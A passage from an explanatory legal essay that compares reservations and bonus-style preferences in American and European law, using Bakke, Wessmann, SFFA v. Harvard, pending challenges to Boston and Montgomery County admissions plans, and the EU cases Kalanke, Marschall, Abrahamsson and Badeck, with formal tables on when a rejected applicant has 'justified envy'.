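As a choice rule, this was close to an Indian set-aside, because minority students who succeeded in the ordinary competition did not count towards the 16 places. From 1971 to 1974, 44 minority students got in through the ordinary competition and 63 through the special programme. The university argued that it had no quota, because it set no ceiling on minority students and would not admit unqualified people to reach 16. Powell thought the label irrelevant, because white applicants could compete for only 84 places while minority applicants could compete for all 100.

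Allan Bakke, who was white, scored 468 out of 500 in 1973 and 549 out of 600 in 1974. The school rejected him both times and admitted special applicants with much lower scores. He had no justified envy of them in the formal sense, because he was not eligible for their places. He would have had justified envy of an ordinary applicant in 1973, and a complaint unrelated to race, if the school had earlier accepted one who scored below 468. The school filled its class over several months, and by the time his application was complete it was accepting no ordinary applicant below 470.

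Five of the nine justices held the programme unlawful and ordered the school to admit Bakke. Of the five, only Powell relied on the constitution. He applied *strict scrutiny*, under which a government must show that its use of race is necessary to achieve a sufficiently important aim. He accepted a diverse student body as such an aim, but not compensation for discrimination by society in general. He thought reserving a fixed number of places was unnecessary because a university could treat race as a "plus" in an applicant's file, as Harvard did. An applicant who lost the last place to someone with a plus would at least have been considered for it. Powell and the four dissenters formed a separate majority for allowing some use of race.

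A reservation and a plus can produce the same list. Suppose two majority applicants, b1 and b2, with scores of 90 and 80, and a minority applicant, a1, compete for two places.

| Score of a1 | One place reserved for the minority | Ten-point bonus for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | b1 and a1 | b1 and a1 |
| 65 | b1 and a1 | b1 and b2 |

If a1 scores 75, b2 loses to a1 under either rule, with the same five-point gap in their scores. Under Powell's reasoning, b2 has a good claim against the reservation and none against the bonus. The reverse is true under the definition of justified envy, because a reservation can justify choosing a lower scorer and a bonus cannot. The bonus can override only a limited gap in scores, as the second row shows, while the reservation can override any gap. Powell relied on a different point, that the reservation kept b2 from competing for one of the places.

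Boston Latin School, the most prestigious of the city's three "exam schools", used a more elaborate rule in 1997. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Wessmann v. Gittens* (Selya, 1998) describes it. The school ranked applicants by a combination of test scores and grades, and only those in the top half qualified. It filled half of its places by rank. It then divided the other half among five racial and ethnic groups, in proportion to their shares of the remaining qualified applicants, and filled each group's places by rank.

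Sarah Wessmann, who was white, ranked 91st for 90 places in the ninth grade. The school filled the first 45 places by rank, reaching the 47th pupil because two chose another school. White pupils made up 40.41% of those remaining, so they received 18 of the other 45 places. Black pupils received 13, Asian pupils nine and Hispanic pupils five. Sarah would have had a place by rank alone, but she did not get one of the 18, while Black and Hispanic pupils ranked between 95th and 150th were admitted.

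This is the over-and-above procedure with a set-aside for every group, including her own. The first 45 places and the 18 set aside for white pupils all went to people who outranked her. She therefore had no justified envy, but she still won her case.

The school committee argued that the policy promoted diversity and repaired the effects of past segregation. Selya assumed without deciding that diversity could be a good enough reason. But the policy considered only race and ethnicity, and Black and Hispanic pupils would have made up 15 to 20% of each class if admission had been by rank alone. Selya concluded that the committee was pursuing racial balance for its own sake. The segregation argument required a "strong basis in evidence", and the committee could not show that segregation had caused the gap in test scores between groups. Its expert had surveyed teachers' attitudes in Kansas City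 but not in Boston.

Selya also noticed that the policy could hurt the pupils it was supposed to help. If Hispanic applicants did well but were few, their small share of the second half of the seats could shut out some who would have got in by rank. This cannot happen under a minimum guarantee for a single group. At another exam school, two Hispanic applicants had lost out to a white one.

The Supreme Court reviewed Harvard's admissions procedure in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Readers rated applicants from 1 to 6 in several categories and could consider race in the overall rating. Committees then discussed and voted on the applicants. When they finally trimmed the provisional list, they saw each applicant's race, eligibility for financial aid, whether the applicant was a recruited athlete and whether a parent had attended Harvard. The university reserved no places and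 did not rank applicants by a single score, so a rejected applicant could not show that someone with a lower score had been admitted. The challenger, an organisation opposed to racial preferences, relied on statistical evidence that Harvard disadvantaged Asian American applicants.

Harvard won at trial and on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to two. *Defanging Diversity* (Kees, 2024) summarises the Court's reasons: Harvard's aims were too vague to measure, and its programme used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. The second reason removes most of Powell's distinction between reserving places and giving some applicants a plus, because when places are limited, a plus for one applicant puts others at a disadvantage even if no places are reserved. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and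 a university may give them credit for the character or ability this shows.

The Court did not require Harvard to select by merit. Kees asks why the challengers did not contest the preferences for athletes, children of graduates or staff, and applicants of special interest to the dean. According to a study by the challengers' expert, over 40% of the white students admitted were in these groups, and about three-quarters of them would have been rejected without the preference. If Harvard had a merit score, such preferences would cause a lot of justified envy. But they are not racial classifications, so they do not trigger strict scrutiny.

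### American rules that avoid racial categories

A school can reserve places by neighbourhood or income instead of race. To defeat such a rule, challengers must prove that both its purpose and its effect are racially discriminatory (Sundaram, 2026, *Supreme Court case could affect admissions reforms for NYC specialized schools*). Courts disagree about what counts as a discriminatory effect.

Boston has defended two such plans for its exam schools. In 2021 it reserved places for the pupils with the best grades in each neighbourhood, in proportion to the number of school-age children there, according to Connecticut Public (2024). The plan resembles the second half of the 1997 rule, with neighbourhoods in place of races. A parents' group sued and lost on appeal in 2023. The judges held that a school district may pursue racial diversity through a plan that does not use race (Vaznis, *Appeals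 court upholds legality of Boston's temporary exam school admission policy*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024.

The coalition sued again in July 2025 over a later plan that sorts applicants into tiers by socioeconomic conditions. In the complaint, Pacific Legal Foundation's *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. Boston School Committee* (2025), the coalition called the tiers racial proxies that favour the group over the individual. Judge Young dismissed the suit on 19 March 2026, calling the plan "race-neutral", according to GBH's *Parents group pledges to fight on after judge dismisses lawsuit* (2026). The coalition has appealed.

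The case that may settle the question comes from Montgomery County in Maryland, which chooses pupils for its selective middle-school programmes in two stages. It first screens all pupils on grades, reading levels and test scores, comparing each score only with those from schools with similar levels of poverty. It then holds a lottery among those who pass. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), arguing for the parents who are suing, say that a pupil at one of the richest schools needed a mathematics score in the 93rd percentile of the district to enter the lottery for the science programmes, while the 60th was enough at one of the poorest. A pupil can therefore enter the lottery while another who scored up to 33 percentile points higher cannot, and scores have no effect on the lottery itself.

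A federal appeals court rejected the parents' claim in February 2026 because Asian American pupils still received a larger share of the places than their share of the applicants. Roper and colleagues count two appeals courts that require a group's share to fall below such a benchmark and two that do not. One of the two that do not ruled in 2024 that New York could still have discriminated against the individuals its programme excluded, even though the number of Asian American pupils admitted under it had risen in some years. The other reached a similar conclusion about Philadelphia in 2026.

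The county's *Brief in Opposition* (Barley, Sagar and McKay, 2026) denies any real conflict, arguing that all four courts require some unequal effect. It also says the county adopted the lottery because the pandemic prevented it from holding its usual examination.

The choice of benchmark can decide a case. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the applicants, and a new rule cuts its share of the places from 46% to 32%. The group has lost almost a third of its places, but its share of the places is still higher than its share of the applicants. In Boston, Judge Young's benchmark was a group's share of all school-age children, which may be even lower than its share of the applicants. A court that looks at individuals would instead ask whether particular pupils lost places because of a racial purpose.

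On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the Maryland case. According to the docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Court will decide only whether challengers must show "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents' brief is due on 10 December and the county's on 19 January 2027. A ruling for the parents would not make the lottery unlawful, because they would still have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and the trial judge found too little in their complaint to suggest one.

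Justices Alito and Thomas have objected in dissent that the benchmark would let an authority deliberately reduce a successful group's share of places, as long as it did not fall below the group's share of applicants. This is a serious problem if the constitution protects individuals, as Selya insisted in Boston. But almost any change to admissions rules means that somebody loses a place. If one pupil's loss is enough to show harm, a challenge depends almost entirely on proof of purpose. Sundaram reports fears that schools would avoid changing their admissions rules because they might be sued, and that this would also deter them from adopting preferences based on income.

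### Three European rules for hiring women

In European Union law, a 1976 directive on equal treatment prohibited sex discrimination in employment but allowed measures that promote equal opportunity by removing inequalities that affect women's chances. The European Court of Justice treated this allowance as an exception to the individual right to equal treatment and read it narrowly.

In *Kalanke v. Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), two employees of Bremen's parks department wanted the same promotion. The city's law gave priority to a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half of the posts at that pay level. An arbitration board judged the candidates equal, so the post went to Heike Glissmann rather than Eckhard Kalanke. The European Court of Justice held that a law may not give women absolute and unconditional priority.

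In *Marschall v. Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), a male teacher lost a promotion under a similar law. This one gave priority to an equally qualified woman unless reasons specific to the man outweighed her priority. The Court accepted the law on condition that the authority considered each candidate's circumstances objectively and used no criteria that discriminated against women. It reasoned that equal qualifications do not give women equal chances, because employers may hold prejudices about women's working lives.

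The Swedish regulation in *Abrahamsson and Anderson v. Fogelqvist* (2000) went further by requiring a university to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man if this was necessary to appoint a woman. The exception was when the difference between them was so great that the appointment would no longer be objective. The selection board at Gothenburg ranked Leif Anderson first on scientific merit but chose a woman under the regulation. She withdrew, and the university appointed another woman, Elisabet Fogelqvist. The Court ruled the regulation unlawful.

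Let θ(m) and θ(w) be the qualifications of the best man and the best woman.

| Case | When the woman gets the post | Gap in his favour that the rule overrides | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* | θ(w) ≥ θ(m) | none | no |
| *Marschall* | θ(w) > θ(m), or they are equal and nothing specific to him tilts the balance | none | yes |
| *Abrahamsson* | she is sufficiently qualified and θ(m) − θ(w) is not too great | any gap up to an unstated limit | no |

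The size of the gap does not explain these results. The Court rejected Bremen's rule even though it never placed a woman above a man with a higher score and so could not cause justified envy. The rule would have no effect in the economists' models, where no two scores are equal.

The difference between *Kalanke* and *Marschall* is also smaller than it looks. If the reasons specific to a man count as a second score, used when candidates tie on the first, a woman still wins every remaining tie. On that reading, the law in *Marschall* is the law in *Kalanke* with a finer ranking. The Court would answer that the finer ranking makes the assessment individual.

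Coarse grading can also let a preference between equals override a difference in points, as when an authority grades candidates with 84 and 80 points both as "very good". Kalanke himself maintained that he was the better qualified candidate. In *Abrahamsson*, the Court allowed a preference between candidates whose merits were "substantially equivalent", again with an individual assessment, but did not set a figure for how close they had to be.

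The Court allows some quotas. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that gave women at least half of the training places in occupations where they were under-represented. It reasoned that the rule reserved training places rather than jobs, and that men could still train elsewhere because the state had no monopoly on training.

### What a claimant must prove

| Challenge | What the claimant shows | What the authority must answer |
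|---|---|---|
| To the procedure, as in *Saurav Yadav* | someone with a lower score got a place for which she was eligible | a reservation required that choice |
| To an American racial preference | race limited the places she could compete for, or counted against her | the preference meets strict scrutiny |
| To an American rule without racial categories | a racial purpose, and an effect measured as the local appeals court requires | the purpose was different, or the effect too small |
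| To a European preference for women | he was at least as well qualified, and the preference was automatic or favoured someone less qualified | the candidates were equal, and it assessed them individually |

Unlike an Indian claimant, someone who challenges a racial preference in the United States may not need a higher score. Justice Powell noted that Bakke could have sued even without proof that he would otherwise have been admitted, because the school had not let him compete for all 100 places.

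Scores become important again when a court decides on a remedy for a winning plaintiff. Once Bakke had shown discrimination, the university had to prove that it would have rejected him anyway, and it conceded that it could not. Its committee had admitted people over several months and used discretion, so there was no fixed choice rule to run again with 100 open places. The school in *Wessmann* did have a fixed rule, which gave Sarah a place when run by rank alone, and the judges ordered the school to admit her.

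Formal conditions can also help a judge see whether a preference does what its defenders claim. Under strict scrutiny, it matters whether another rule would achieve the same aim while displacing fewer people, and whether the preference sometimes harms the people it is meant to help. Both questions can be tested on possible sets of applicants, and so can the question in *Kalanke* of whether a man could ever win a tie. A single appointment cannot settle this, because the laws of Bremen and North Rhine-Westphalia may well lead to the same result in that case.

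A judge cannot use such a test to determine whether the aim is permissible or why an authority chose its rule. If each racial group in a city lived in a different neighbourhood, reserving places by race could select exactly the same pupils as reserving them by neighbourhood, but American courts would review the two rules differently.

An admissions rule can become unlawful even if it doesn't change. In 1975 a federal court ordered Boston Latin to fill at least 35% of each entering class with Black and Hispanic pupils, to help remedy segregation in the city's schools. By 1987 the appeals court was satisfied that the city no longer segregated pupils when assigning them to schools, and the order lapsed. The city kept the rule voluntarily until a rejected applicant challenged it in 1995, and the following year a court ordered the school to admit her.
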